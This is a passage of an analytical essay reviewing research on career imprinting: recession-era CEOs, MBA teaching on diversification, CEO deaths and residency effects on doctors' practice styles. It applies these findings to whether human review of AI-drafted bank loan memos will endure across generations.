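The pattern is less consistent in organizations with a single leader, where a leader's past is easiest to connect with what happens to employees. In these organizations, a woman leader with the representation imprint was better for women's relative wages than one without it, but worse for their chances of a permanent contract. Having started under a woman chief executive had no clear effect on either. If an imprint worked the same way in every organization a leader joined, we would expect the effects on wages and contracts to point in the same direction more often.

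The organization a manager joins also seems to matter. In another chapter, Wiersma finds that women leaders were more likely to advance equality in organizations that women had founded. A manager with a strong review habit may similarly achieve more at a bank that already respects careful work.

Events outside the firm can reverse the effect of a norm that a manager brings to it. Copenhagen Business School's *Can #MeToo Change Executives' Views on Gender Equality?* describes Michael Mueller and Taco Reus's study of American technology firms. Before #MeToo, firms whose chief executives came from more male-dominated cultures employed fewer women in senior management. Afterwards, these executives increased women's representation more than their peers did. They had acquired their norms through upbringing rather than from an employer, but a public scandal over an AI error might similarly change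 managers' review habits.

### Habits that do not suit the new firm

In *Unpacking Prior Experience*, Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008) studied the call centers of a large American insurer, using records on 771 applicants, of whom the insurer hired 197. They distinguished the useful skill that experienced recruits bring from the habits they formed elsewhere. Supervisors and personnel managers rated employees' skill on a five-point scale, and performance was rated on a six-point scale in a separate annual review.

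People with more experience in the same occupation had more skill, and skill improved their performance. But among people with equal skill, those with more experience performed slightly worse. According to the estimates, someone with four years of experience would be rated about 0.08 points lower than an equally skilled colleague with one year, or about an eighth of the typical spread in ratings. The two effects roughly canceled out, so experience had no clear effect on performance overall.

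Dokko and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to habits and assumptions that did not fit the company. For example, claims adjusters at many insurers haggle over settlements, while this company charged more and competed on service. One manager described a recruit from another insurer whose customer complained that an appraiser was late. The recruit gave the customer the appraiser's phone number, but the manager expected him to call the appraiser himself.

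Several other results fit this explanation. Experience in other occupations did not lower ratings, and experience in the same occupation lowered them less for people whose supervisors considered them adaptable or who felt at home in the company's culture. Time at the company did not clearly weaken this effect on ratings, although it did reduce the skill advantage from experience. But with 197 employees, the study could easily have missed a gradual improvement.

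These employees were not managers. The study also counted experience from any stage of their careers, so it is not evidence of a sensitive period. But it suggests that people carry ways of working into firms where those ways are unwelcome. The ratings also reflect what the employer valued. If a careful loan officer moved to a bank that rewards speed, she might get a lower rating for the same habit that would have caught the warehouse sale.

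### Why alumni might resemble each other anyway

In Phillips's study, lawyers who had joined firms with a higher proportion of women partners were more likely to promote women in their own firms later. He reads this as a sign that some of them had chosen those firms because they had more women partners. The parent firm's record still made a difference after he accounted for this, so his results suggest both selection and an effect of the employer.

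A firm can also seem to have changed people when researchers study only those who were promoted. Suppose a strict bank and a lax bank each train 100 careful and 100 careless people, and neither changes any of them. The strict bank promotes 40 of the careful and 10 of the careless, while the lax bank promotes 25 of each. Of those promoted, 80% at the strict bank are careful, compared with 50% at the lax bank. A researcher who studies only this group may conclude that strict training makes people careful. Wiersma raises a related concern that women who become directors may be the ones who adapted best to male-dominated workplaces, while others left.

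Later employers can add to the resemblance. Higgins advises organizations to look for candidates with the imprint they need, and Bridgespan notes that other firms seek out product managers trained at Procter & Gamble. If banks hire a strict bank's alumni to run their risk departments, those alumni will keep checking because their new jobs require it. This would look like an imprint even if they would have stopped checking in any other job.

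Alumni who stay in touch may also help each other keep a habit. A former trainee who still has lunch with her old colleagues knows what they would think of an unread memo. LSAC's *Law School Alumni Networks and Legal Labor Markets* examined the lawyers at the 250 largest American law firms and found that they sort into practice areas partly by law school. Old ties can therefore influence whom people work with years later, though these ties came from school, not an employer. Higgins warns of groupthink when an executive brings in people who already know each other well.

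She counts connections as part of the imprint, so this is not a flaw for her purposes. But it matters for predicting how long human review will last, because a habit that depends on a circle of former colleagues may weaken as they retire, even in people who are still working.

The studies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Study | What the design helps with | What could still explain the result |
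|---|---|---|
| Higgins | Comparing several employers reduces the chance that the industry explains everything. | The firms hired different people, and those who rose are easier to find. |
| Phillips | Recording the parent's women partners when the founder joined accounts for some selection. | Founders had other reasons for choosing a firm, and most lawyers never found one. |
| Liu and colleagues | Accounting for the reasons behind the choice of mentor makes the mentor's other traits closer to random. | Scientists had reasons that nobody recorded. |
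| Eesley and Wang | Random assignment rules out selection. | Students may have stayed in touch with their mentors. |
| Wiersma | Following employees within a job rules out fixed differences between them. | Some kinds of executive are more likely to reach a board. |
| Dokko and colleagues | Data on rejected applicants help correct for the insurer's own choice of recruits. | Earlier employers may have selected people too. |

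None of these designs separates the effects of an imprint from those of continuing contact with former colleagues or mentors. Tilcsik found that early conditions had lasting effects in professional services, and he says the next question is whether people carry those effects to other organizations.

### How to study the alumni of a strict bank

A study of review habits could borrow the reasoning of Liu and colleagues. Trainees may choose a bank because it is strict, but they rarely choose their first supervisor. If a bank assigns trainees to whichever team has a vacancy, some will work for a supervisor who opens the accounts behind every memo and others for one who skims. Researchers would need to record each supervisor's habits at the time, because trainees' memories of a strict boss may change to suit their later careers. They would also need to follow all the trainees, including those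 who never became managers or who left banking.

Years later, each participant would review a set of loan memos, some with planted errors like the warehouse sale. The set should include memos written by people and by AI, since a review habit might survive for only one kind. The researchers could separate inclination from skill by recording which source documents a participant opens before signing, then telling her that one memo contains an error and asking her to find it. If she finds an error she missed earlier, she probably has the skill but did not look hard enough the first time.

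The study would also need to record how much time and authority participants have in their present jobs, what their employers reward, and how often they see people from their first team. The most informative participants would be those who now work at lax banks and have lost touch with their old colleagues. If those among them who had a strict first supervisor still open the accounts more often than the rest, neither present incentives nor contact with old colleagues would explain the difference well.

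Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose people trained by strict supervisors catch an error planted in a memo 60% of the time and the others 50%. If each person reviewed one memo, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving each person several memos would reduce that number. But the study would take many years if it began with new trainees, and they would belong to the AI-native cohort. To study the pre-AI cohort, researchers would have to find a bank that kept records of its old team assignments and enough marked-up drafts to show how its supervisors reviewed work.

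## Executives formed in recessions and business-school eras

Studies of a firm's alumni can rarely rule out selection, so economists use recessions, which nobody chooses, to test whether early conditions affect how people later run large companies. They look for differences in managerial style, meaning a manager's own consistent approach to decisions such as how much to borrow or invest, as distinct from the firm's. There is good evidence that starting work in a recession alters a person's career. It is much less certain that such people, as chief executives (CEOs), run a company differently from how its board already wanted it run.

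### Starting work in a recession

*Shaped by Booms and Busts* (Schoar and Zuo, 2011, revised 2017) compared CEOs who entered the labor market in a recession with CEOs who entered it in better years.

Schoar and Zuo estimated when each manager started work by adding 24 to the year of birth. Using the actual year of the first job would have introduced selection bias, because graduates facing a bad job market can stay at university for another year, and the best-informed may be the likeliest to do so. Managers can't choose their year of birth, and 24 was the most common age for a first full-time job. About 21% of the managers started at that age, nearly twice as many as at 23, and 16% started at 25. Under this rule, a manager born in 1946 counts as a recession starter because the American economy was in recession in 1970, while one born in 1948 does not, regardless of when they actually started.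 The rule misclassifies some managers, but such errors usually make a real effect harder to detect rather than create a false one.

They also compared managers only with others born in the same decade. This helps separate the effects of age, period and cohort, since recessions come and go within a decade while ageing and long-run trends move steadily.

Schoar and Zuo found some biographical information on more than 5,300 people who ran large listed American companies between 1992 and 2010. For 2,058 of them, they assembled a full work history with no gap longer than three years. Of these, 21% had started their careers in a recession.

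CEOs who started their careers in recessions were more likely to begin at a private company and less likely to begin at one of the ten firms best known for producing CEOs. The first listed company they worked for had about 25% lower sales. They became CEO a year and a half sooner, after fewer posts, but at smaller companies. Schoar and Zuo report that company size and pay were both about 20% lower, though their detailed estimate for pay is 16%, and only one of their two pay measures shows a clear difference.

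To study style they needed less biographical detail, so they could use 4,152 CEOs. They looked at what changed when a recession starter took over a company from someone who had started in a better year, or the reverse. Lasting differences between companies therefore can't explain the results:

| Company policy or result | Difference under a CEO who started in a recession |
|---|---|
| Spending on buildings and equipment | Lower by 0.4% of the company's assets |
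| Spending on research and development | Lower by 0.4% of assets |
| Debt | Lower by 0.8 percentage points |
| Sales growth | Lower by 1.6 percentage points |
| Effective tax rate | Higher by 1.7 percentage points |
| Return on assets | No clear difference |

Most of this looks like caution, except that the recession starters also held less cash. Schoar and Zuo suggest a link with the higher taxes these CEOs' companies paid, since American companies often kept cash abroad to avoid tax. CEOs who started in a boom did not differ from those who started in ordinary years, so the effect seems specific to recessions.

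Hiring could still introduce selection, because an employer that takes only a few graduates in a bad year may pick the cautious ones. Schoar and Zuo found no sign of this in what they could observe. Recession starters were about as likely as other CEOs to have attended elite universities and had about as many degrees, and recession years produced as many future CEOs as other years. But biographies don't record caution, and they accept that unobserved differences may explain part of the result.

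### How much the first job explains

A recession could influence young managers in two ways. They might learn thrift wherever they work, because everyone who starts in a lean year hears a lot about cutting costs. Or they might join different employers than they otherwise would have, and those employers might shape them.

Schoar and Zuo tested whether the general mood or the first employer was responsible for the difference in careers. They repeated their comparison while holding constant whether the first employer was private and how large the first listed employer was. The difference between two people who joined similar firms, one in a recession and one not, should shrink if the employer was responsible and stay the same if the general mood was.

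The gap between executives who started their careers in recessions and those who didn't shrank by roughly 20% to 50%, depending on the outcome. Recession starters' lead in reaching the top job fell from 1.55 years to 1.19 years. The gap in the size of the companies they ran fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. The gap in pay fell by 17%.

These results suggest that the employer accounts for a good part of the effect on careers. At least half of most gaps remained, but the general mood doesn't necessarily explain the remainder, because size and ownership are poor measures of what a first job was like. Schoar and Zuo might have explained more if they had known how tight each trainee's budget was or what the first supervisor insisted on. But a first job is partly a choice, so some of what they attribute to the employer may be selection.

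This test also covers careers, not management style. Schoar and Zuo do not report how much of the lower debt or investment the first job explains, so it is an inference that small, frugal employers taught these CEOs to be careful with money. By analogy, a trainee's first bank might matter more for her review habits than whether ChatGPT existed when she joined.

### Growing up in the Depression

In *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences* (2011), Malmendier, Tate and Yan expected CEOs who had grown up during the Great Depression to distrust capital markets and rely on their companies' own money. Their sample for this question had 343 CEOs of large American companies between 1980 and 1994, 132 of them born between 1920 and 1929.

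Researchers measured caution using the interest companies paid on their debt, which reduces a company's tax bill up to the point where it may not have enough profit to set the interest against. They divided the interest a company could pay before this advantage began to fall by the interest it actually paid. A company that pays $10 million and could have paid $40 million scores 4, about the average in their sample. The score was about 0.5 higher, or 13% of the average, under CEOs from the Depression generation, after the researchers accounted for the CEO's age. These CEOs did not issue more shares to make up for the lower debt.

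The result was less robust when Malmendier and colleagues compared different CEOs of the same company. One explanation they offer is that companies can easily see a candidate's generation, so cautious companies may have picked cautious CEOs.

The effect, if it is real, would come from upbringing rather than a career imprint, because people born in the 1920s turned 24 between 1944 and 1953, well after the Depression. Schoar and Zuo argue that the timing of the first job is what matters, but their comparison within decades of birth removes whatever the whole Depression generation had in common. It can show that the start of a career has its own effect, but it can't rule out an effect of childhood.

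The same generation also fought in the Second World War, which seems to have had the opposite effect. Malmendier and colleagues found that CEOs with military experience took on more debt than their predecessors or successors at the same company. The effect came mainly from veterans of that war, whose companies had debt ratios 25% above the sample average. Because of the draft, many of them had not chosen to serve. Some members of this generation therefore had a reason to fear debt, some had a reason to tolerate risk, and some had both. The pre-AI cohort may be just as mixed in its attitude to checking.

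The Depression also affected experienced managers. Schoar and Zuo describe research by Graham and Narasimhan on companies whose presidents were already in office when it began. These companies cut their debt, then borrowed more in the 1940s after those presidents had left. A large enough shock may change experienced managers as well as beginners, which weakens the case for a sensitive period in the first years of work.

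### What business schools taught about diversification

Business schools provide a different kind of test, because their teaching on diversification, a company's expansion into unrelated lines of business, reversed within a generation. Up to the 1960s, management scholars generally approved of it. In the 1970s, financial economics became the dominant discipline in business schools and brought with it agency theory, which holds that managers may pursue their own interests at the expense of shareholders. Supporters of the theory came to treat diversification as a prime example of this behavior.

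Jung and Shin (2019), in *Learning Not to Diversify*, asked whether students carried these lessons with them to the top. They studied CEOs of 640 large American corporations from 1985 to 2015. In a summary for managers, *Business School Really Does Influence How Students Make Decisions Later On* (2018), they give the number of CEOs as 2,031 and compare those who had an MBA with those who did not:

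| When the CEO studied for an MBA | Likelihood of diversifying, compared with CEOs without an MBA |
|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 17% higher |
| In the 1970s | 24% lower |
| From 1980 | 30% lower |

The most persuasive evidence is that the difference in diversification between MBAs and other CEOs changed direction when the teaching did. If business schools merely attracted ambitious people who like to buy companies, MBAs from every era should have diversified more than other CEOs. The negative effect from the 1970s on also appeared only among graduates of the 50 business schools ranked highest in finance, which fits the teaching explanation.

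Jung and Shin also looked at Harvard, where a quarter of the MBAs in their sample had studied. Michael Jensen, the best-known advocate of agency theory, began teaching it there in 1985. CEOs who attended after that were nearly 83% less likely to diversify than those who had attended before. This figure is probably based on few people, because the average manager in Schoar and Zuo's data became a CEO at about 47, and most students from the late 1980s would not have become CEOs until well into the 2000s.

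Jung and Shin say they cannot be sure the MBA caused the difference, since unknown factors might lead a company both to hire an MBA and to avoid diversifying. A board that wanted to sell off unrelated businesses in 1995 might well have looked for a CEO with a degree from a school strong in finance. That would produce much the same results, including an effect limited to the top 50 schools. The effect also depended on how much discretion a CEO had, since a belief learned at school can't change a company if the CEO isn't free to act on it.

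The new teaching took nearly 20 years to reach top management according to Jung and Shin's journal article, or 20 to 30 years according to the summary. They use this delay to explain why many companies stayed diversified well into the 1980s. If training in how to check AI output took as long, a course that began in 2026 would influence CEOs between about 2046 and 2056, and heads of credit and other middle managers sooner.

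### Do styles move with managers?

All of these studies infer a CEO's style from what a company did while that person ran it. But boards appoint CEOs, and a board that wants lower costs can choose somebody known for cutting them. The company's policy would then change with the CEO even though the board caused the change.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, approached the question by following managers who changed firms. If an executive borrows unusually little at one company and again at another, the habit seems to belong to the executive. They identified slightly more than 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms, about 600 firms in all, and estimated

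y = α + γ + βX + λ(CEO) + λ(CFO) + λ(other) + ε

Here y is a policy of one firm in one year, such as its dividends. The term α captures what was common to all firms that year, γ the firm's usual level, and βX its changing circumstances, such as its cash flow. Each λ measures how far firms depart from their usual level when a particular manager is there. The remainder, ε, is unexplained. The method requires managers who change firms, because it can't separate the effect of a manager who spends a whole career at one firm from the effect of the firm itself.

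Adding the managers to the equation improved its fit for many policies. The share of variation it explained rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions and from 91% to 96% for capital spending. For debt it rose only from 39% to 41%. Finance chiefs and other executives accounted for that gain, and the CEOs as a group had no detectable effect. This counts against the idea that a CEO's early years determine how much a company borrows.

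Bertrand and Schoar also found that older generations of CEOs were more conservative and that CEOs with MBAs were more aggressive. If Jung and Shin are right, the MBA result is an average across people who learned opposite lessons.

Because executives are not assigned to firms at random, Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured managers' causal effect on firms. They offered two readings of their results. One is that managers impose their styles on firms that control them poorly, and the other is that boards choose managers for their styles. They also mentioned a third possibility, that a manager who happened to be at a firm during a wave of acquisitions gets a reputation as an acquirer, and other firms hire her for that reason.

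Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to remove the effect of the board's choice by studying CEOs who left for reasons unrelated to company policy. An earlier version, which Small (2011) introduced as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and used departures due to death, health problems and, for some tests, natural retirement.

A new CEO's style could raise or lower debt, so Fee and colleagues measured the size of policy changes, regardless of direction. Suppose a typical company's debt ratio moves five points, up or down, over a few years under the same CEO. If successors bring their own styles, the ratio should move by more than five points after a CEO dies. Fee and colleagues found that changes after CEO deaths were no larger than usual. The earlier version of their paper reports no abnormal changes in asset growth, investment,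 debt or profitability.

After departures that were not accidents of this kind, Fee and colleagues did find abnormally large changes in policy, and these changes were larger where the company could probably draw on more candidates. They still think managers' styles can have real effects, but they think boards expect those effects when they appoint a CEO. A board that was content with its late CEO will look for someone similar, so policy will barely change even if styles matter a great deal.

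They also found that managers in their data did not carry a style from one employer to the next, which is harder to reconcile with career imprinting. An imprint by definition survives a change of employer, so if this is right, the styles seen in financial accounts are not imprints.

Fee and colleagues also argued that the usual statistical tests for manager effects are unsuitable. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, supported this argument. They tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and mostly got weaker ones. When they then randomly assigned managers to firms where the managers had never worked, the manager effects were generally as strong as in the real data. One likely reason is that company policies drift slowly, so almost any run of three or four years looks distinctive, whoever was in charge. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers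 on Systematic Risk*, also tracked managers across firms and concluded that they affect how strongly a company's shares move with the market. But the random-assignment result is a reason for caution about any study that relies on this method.

This criticism applies less to the recession study because it tests one difference, predicted in advance, instead of hundreds of personal effects. As a placebo test, Schoar and Zuo randomly labeled CEOs as recession starters 1,000 times. For capital spending, only seven of these labelings gave a result as strong as the real one. However, the real recession starters share a handful of birth years, which random labels do not reproduce, so something else about those years could still be responsible.

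Schoar and Zuo also consider whether the board's choice of CEO could explain the change in spending. If a board had already decided to economize and hired a frugal CEO to suit, spending might have started to fall before she arrived. They found no significant shift in the year before the appointment and conclude that the change requires the CEO's presence. This reasonably answers the suggestion that the CEO merely inherits a program, but a board could also hire someone to make cuts and tell her to begin on her first day. Schoar and Zuo say that their estimates do not show what would happen if a company received a recession starter at random. They describe the estimates as a likely mixture of the CEO's own effect and changes in what the company needed.

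### Later evidence from CEO deaths

*Good and Bad CEOs*, by Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023, revised May 2026), is the largest recent test of whether individual CEOs matter. They identified 449 CEOs who died in office at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. By their count, Fee and colleagues' study had 109. They separated the 152 sudden deaths from those that followed an illness.

On average, share prices barely moved in the days around a CEO's sudden death, but one company in ten lost at least 13% of its value and another one in ten gained at least 11%. Investors evidently thought that some CEOs were hard to replace and that others were holding their companies back.

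The investors' reactions had some predictive value. Over the next three years, the failure rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than that of similar companies where the share price had reacted worst, and 5.7 points lower where it had reacted best. Profitability, sales growth, dividends and cash holdings also changed by unusual amounts in both directions.

Fee and colleagues also looked at the spread of changes, not only the average, so gains and losses that cancel out can't by themselves explain why they found nothing. The difference may come from the larger sample or mixing the two kinds of death. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual changes in profitability after deaths that followed an illness.

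*Do CEOs Matter* found that profitability, investment and sales growth fell at Danish companies, most of them private, after the CEO died. They also fell after a death in the CEO's family, when the same person was still in charge but presumably distracted. The evidence that CEOs matter is therefore fairly strong now, at least for some companies.

None of this shows that CEOs' early years are why they matter. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices fell by 3.4% on average when the CEO who died was under 59, and rose by 4.4% when the CEO was over 65. Older CEOs may have held to the habits of an earlier era, but they may also have been tired or hard to remove. The CEO and firm characteristics recorded in the study, including age, together explained only a small part of how share prices reacted. Even if the era in which CEOs started out does affect them, it could explain little of the difference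 between one CEO and another.

### The supply of careful managers and the demand for them

On this evidence, early conditions probably influence which styles are available in a generation of managers, and boards strongly influence which of those styles a company gets. Schoar and Zuo similarly suggest that after a long period of growth, many managers will know how to run an expanding company but few will know how to rescue a failing one.

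A cohort's early experience would hardly matter to companies if every board could find an executive with the style it wanted. Several signs suggest that supply is limited. Jenter and colleagues point out that an executive's death should have little effect if the company can quickly hire someone similar, yet some companies suffer badly. They also cite Italian research by Sauvagnat and Schivardi, which found that companies suffered from an executive's death only where the local labor market was thin.

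Schoar and Zuo (2016), in *Does the Market Value CEO Styles?*, used share prices to test whether CEOs who started their careers in recessions are scarce. They examined 2,249 changes of CEO between 1992 and 2007. When a recession starter replaced someone who had started in a better year, the company's shares rose by about 1.2% relative to its industry over three days. When neither CEO was a recession starter, they rose by 0.1%. Schoar and Zuo reason that if companies could always hire a recession starter when they needed one, investors would have expected the appointment and the share price would not have moved.

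Investors may have been reacting to the cost cutting that the appointment signaled rather than to the person. A scarce and valuable skill should also command higher pay, yet in the earlier study recession starters earned about 11% less than other CEOs, even at companies of similar size and profitability, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Shareholders may have been paying these CEOs less than they were worth, or the skill may be less scarce than the share prices suggest.

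The same reasoning can be applied to human review. Suppose 100 banks each need a head of credit, and 60 of them want one who is inclined to open the accounts behind a memo. In 2026, 80 of the 100 candidates have this inclination. If banks can recognize it, all 60 get what they want. By 2046 most candidates belong to the AI-native cohort, and suppose only 40 have it. Then 20 banks go without. But if only 30 banks still want such a person in 2046, all 30 find one, and the change of cohort makes no difference to them. With perfect matching, the number of banks that get the careful manager they want is

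min(S, D)

where S is the number of inclined candidates and D the number of banks that want one. A cohort with fewer careful people reduces review only when S falls below D. Until then a survey of banks could find no decline at all, even if young managers were much less inclined to check.

The formula assumes that a bank can tell which candidates check. Published accounts show a former CEO's attitude to debt, but they don't show whether a candidate used to read the documents behind a memo, and nearly everyone will claim to have done so. If banks couldn't tell at all, they would in effect hire at random. In 2046, only 24 of the 60 banks that wanted a careful head of credit would then get one, and the other 16 careful managers would end up at banks that hadn't asked for them. A cohort's early experience could therefore matter more for review than for debt, because boards would be less able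 to select for review. The audits and planted errors used to measure review would also help banks hire for it.

Demand may also change while the cohorts do. Regulation or an expensive mistake could raise it. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, suggest that it also depends on the work. In their model, owners want managers with expertise in a specific task only when the environment is complex. In complex environments, managers focus their limited attention on what they know best, and small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions. A bank with complicated business loans would then have more reason to look for someone who can analyze accounts in detail than a bank that mostly approves small overdrafts.

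The supply of careful reviewers can also respond to demand, but slowly. If banks paid more for careful reviewers, some trainees would learn the skill and some banks would start to teach it. In Schoar and Zuo's data, future CEOs took an average of about 22 years to reach the position. Heads of credit may need less time, but a bank that notices a shortage in 2046 would still have to wait years for the people it had just begun to train.

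## How long early training lasts when the surroundings change

Boards tend to appoint chief executives whose habits they already like, so a company's accounts can hardly show whether an old habit has survived in new surroundings. Medicine offers a better test because researchers know where each American doctor did a residency, the several years of supervised work at a teaching hospital that follow medical school. Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, identified 6,662 internists (doctors of adult medicine) who first took their certifying exam in 2002. By 2016, 72% of them practiced outside the region where they had trained.

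Doctors' habits are also easier to observe than those of chief executives, who make a few large decisions and share them with a board. A doctor makes thousands of small decisions, and insurance claims record them patient by patient. Doctors in some American regions order far more visits, tests and procedures than doctors elsewhere for similar patients, so moving between regions can be a large change of surroundings.

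The comparison with managers is limited, though, because most of these studies measure how much care doctors give, which is not the same as examining someone else's work. An extra scan also brings in money, whereas checking a memo usually doesn't. Doyle and Staiger (2021), in *Physician Group Influences on Treatment Intensity and Health*, cite research by Clemens and Gottlieb in which a 2% rise in fees from Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, led doctors to provide 3% more care. A habit of generous treatment may therefore last longer than a habit of checking. Doctors who move also keep doing familiar work with new colleagues, while many managers who now receive AI drafts have stayed in the same place and seen their work change.

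### Spending after residency

Chen, Petterson and colleagues (2014), in *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training and Subsequent Expenditures*, asked whether doctors who train in regions where care is expensive later provide more expensive care. They studied family doctors and internists who finished residency between 1992 and 2010. The sample had 2,851 doctors and 491,948 Medicare patients, according to the American Medical Association's summary, *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns*.

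Doctors who trained in high-spending regions spent an average of $1,847 more per Medicare patient than doctors who trained in low-spending ones, according to George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014). The gap fell to $522 after Chen and colleagues accounted for differences between patients, doctors and communities, so more than two thirds of the original gap may have had little to do with training.

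The gap was widest among doctors in their first seven years after residency, at $2,434 per patient, or 29%. It was smaller among more senior doctors but lasted for up to 15 years. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference among doctors who had finished residency 16 to 19 years earlier.

Doctors who stay near their old hospital have little reason to change, so it is more useful to compare doctors who trained in different places and now work in similar ones. AJMC's *Residency Has Lasting Effect on Spending Habits of Doctors* (2014) reports that, among doctors practicing in high-spending regions, those who had trained in low-spending regions still spent $1,926 a year less per patient than those who had trained in high-spending regions.

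Chen and colleagues compared junior and senior doctors using a single year of Medicare claims, 2011, as The Hospitalist notes. Because they didn't follow the same doctors over time, their study can't establish that early habits wear off in about sixteen years. The most senior doctors had finished training between 1992 and 1995. If regions trained doctors more similarly then than they did later, these doctors' habits never differed much by region, and a cohort effect would look like fading. A one-year survey of managers has the same problem, since it can't separate age from generation.

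Early training also seems to affect some habits much more than others. *Assessing Correlations of Physicians' Practice Intensity and Certainty During Residency Training* cites research linking conflict-of-interest policies during residency to what doctors later prescribed. Such a policy is a rule about how to decide, so it resembles a review norm more than a level of spending does. But Doyle and Staiger describe a study by Epstein and Nicholson in which residency programs explained only about 2% of the variation in doctors' cesarean rates.

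### Cardiologists who move

Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed the same cardiologists before and after a move, which Chen and colleagues could not do. The habit was their use of cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart, often to look for blocked arteries. Some regions use the procedure far more than others.

Cardiologists who started in the same region and later moved to very different ones had practiced alike before they left, which makes it less likely that the keenest users picked regions that suited them. In the first year after the move, a cardiologist's own rate changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for every point of difference between the old and new regions, and it did not drift further after that.

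Suppose a cardiologist leaves a region where 60% of a certain kind of patient get a catheterization, and she does the same as her colleagues there. In her new region the figure is 40%. If b is the size of the response, then

her new rate = 60 + b × (40 − 60)

Her rate falls to 48% if b is 0.6 and to 44% if b is 0.8. That leaves her 4 to 8 points above her new colleagues, or between a fifth and two fifths of the old difference. Judging by Molitor's results, she will still be in that range several years later.

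Some of that drop may reflect hospital capacity rather than a change of habit. Molitor's measure of the surroundings includes capacity, and a cardiologist whose new hospital has fewer catheterization rooms has to do fewer catheterizations, whatever she prefers. The response of 0.6 to 0.8 therefore probably overstates how readily people give up their own inclinations. Similarly, a bank that allows five minutes for each memo would make a careful manager review less thoroughly, even if her inclinations hadn't changed.

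The part that survives may not be a career imprint either. These cardiologists brought habits from the last place they had worked, which for many was probably not where they had trained. If early training has a more lasting effect than later jobs, the fraction that remains from residency could be larger than a fifth to two fifths.

In *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues find a larger role for doctors themselves. Using moves by both patients and doctors, they attribute at least a third of regional differences in health care use to how intensively local doctors treat people. By their conservative estimate, doctors matter three times as much as all other supply-side factors, such as hospitals, combined. Two fifths of the doctors' share comes from differences in the mix of specialties in each area. The other three fifths comes from differences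 in style within a specialty, and would by itself outweigh the other supply-side factors by nearly two to one.

For cardiologists, Molitor's numbers imply roughly the reverse. This may be because catheterization needs a special room and a team, while overall use of health care includes many things a doctor can decide alone, such as asking a patient to come back in a month. If so, habits survive a move best when a person can act on them without much help. This is mildly encouraging for human review, because a manager with the time and access can open a company's accounts on her own.

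### New colleagues, same town

A move to another region changes nearly everything at once, but Young, Zepeda and colleagues (2023) studied a narrower change in *Physician practice migration and changes in practice style*. They tracked primary care doctors in Massachusetts over eight years as they moved to sites where they shared a physical workspace with new colleagues, and examined their habit of referring patients for MRI scans that evidence-based standards did not support. This habit is closer to human review than total spending is, because a doctor has to compare the patient with a standard before ordering the scan.

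The doctors soon referred patients for inappropriate scans about as often as their new colleagues did on average, whether that was more or less often than before. Each percentage point of difference between the old and new workplaces' rates changed a patient's chance of an inappropriate referral by about 14%, so a 5% chance would rise to about 5.7% if the new workplace's rate were one point higher. Doctors adapted less when their new colleagues differed more from one another, so a newcomer's old habits may fade quickly only in a fairly uniform workplace.

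The employer can also have an effect. Young's team found in an earlier study that doctors in Massachusetts became more inclined to order MRI scans once a hospital employed them (covered in Health Imaging's *Odds of inappropriate MRI referral jump 20%*). Advice alone seems to do little. By 2017, studies had found only limited effects in primary care from Choosing Wisely, a national campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments (American Family Physician, 2017).

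Doyle and Staiger studied an even smaller change of surroundings. Many American doctors belong to a practice group, and several groups can work in the same hospital. Doyle and Staiger used Medicare claims from 2008 to 2016 to follow internists who switched groups without leaving the hospital, so the building, equipment and hospital rules stayed the same.

Internists who joined a more intensive group immediately treated patients more intensively. If the new group's payments per doctor were 10% higher than the old group's, the newcomer's own payments rose by about 3% (an elasticity of about 0.3). Moves to less intensive groups reduced intensity by about as much. The patients were no sicker than before, and their health did not measurably change. Some of the shift may have been in how doctors coded their work for billing rather than the care they gave.

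Doyle and Staiger attribute about 18% of the difference in intensity between groups in the same hospital to the groups and 82% to the doctors in them. But the 82% covers everything the doctors bring with them, including temperament and beliefs about which treatments work, so it isn't a measure of early training alone. Doctors may also choose their groups. Doyle and Staiger point out that someone who wants to practice differently may need to change groups.

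Researchers found similar shifts at different points in doctors' careers. If the first working years were a sensitive period after which habits became hard to change, senior doctors would be expected to shift less. This doesn't rule out a stronger effect from early training, but it suggests that thirty years of doing something one way does little to stop doctors from changing when their colleagues do it differently.

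### What doctors can still do ten years later

Weng and colleagues measured what doctors were able to do, whereas all of the studies above observed what doctors did at work. To stay certified, American internists had to pass another exam about ten years after their first. Both exams contain questions where the correct answer is the most conservative option offered, such as watching and waiting. Two coders picked out these questions, and Weng and colleagues compared each doctor's results on them in 2002 with those from 2011 to 2015.

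They had both results for 2,714 internists who had left the region where they trained. They ranked the new regions by how many doctor visits patients received in their last six months of life. Among internists with the same score in 2002, those working in the most intensive fifth of regions scored 0.22 standard deviations lower than those in the least intensive fifth. That is the difference between the 44th and 53rd percentiles.

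In practical terms the gap is small. A standard deviation is about 13% of the conservative questions, and an exam had 16 of them on average. After ten years in very different surroundings, the two groups were therefore less than half a question apart:

0.22 × 13% × 16 ≈ 0.46

The test was short, so its results are more informative about the groups than about any single doctor. Weng and colleagues compared people with equal starting scores, which isolated what the new region had added or taken away but could not measure how much of the original training survived.

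They suggest that doctors in intensive regions refer more patients to specialists and so get less practice managing cases themselves. Lack of practice could also explain the loss of skill among endoscopists who grew used to AI. Another possible explanation is that exam scores matter more for getting and keeping a job in less intensive regions, so doctors there study harder. The gap in overall exam scores was almost the same size, at 0.21 standard deviations, so intensive regions may weaken clinical knowledge in general rather than restraint in particular.

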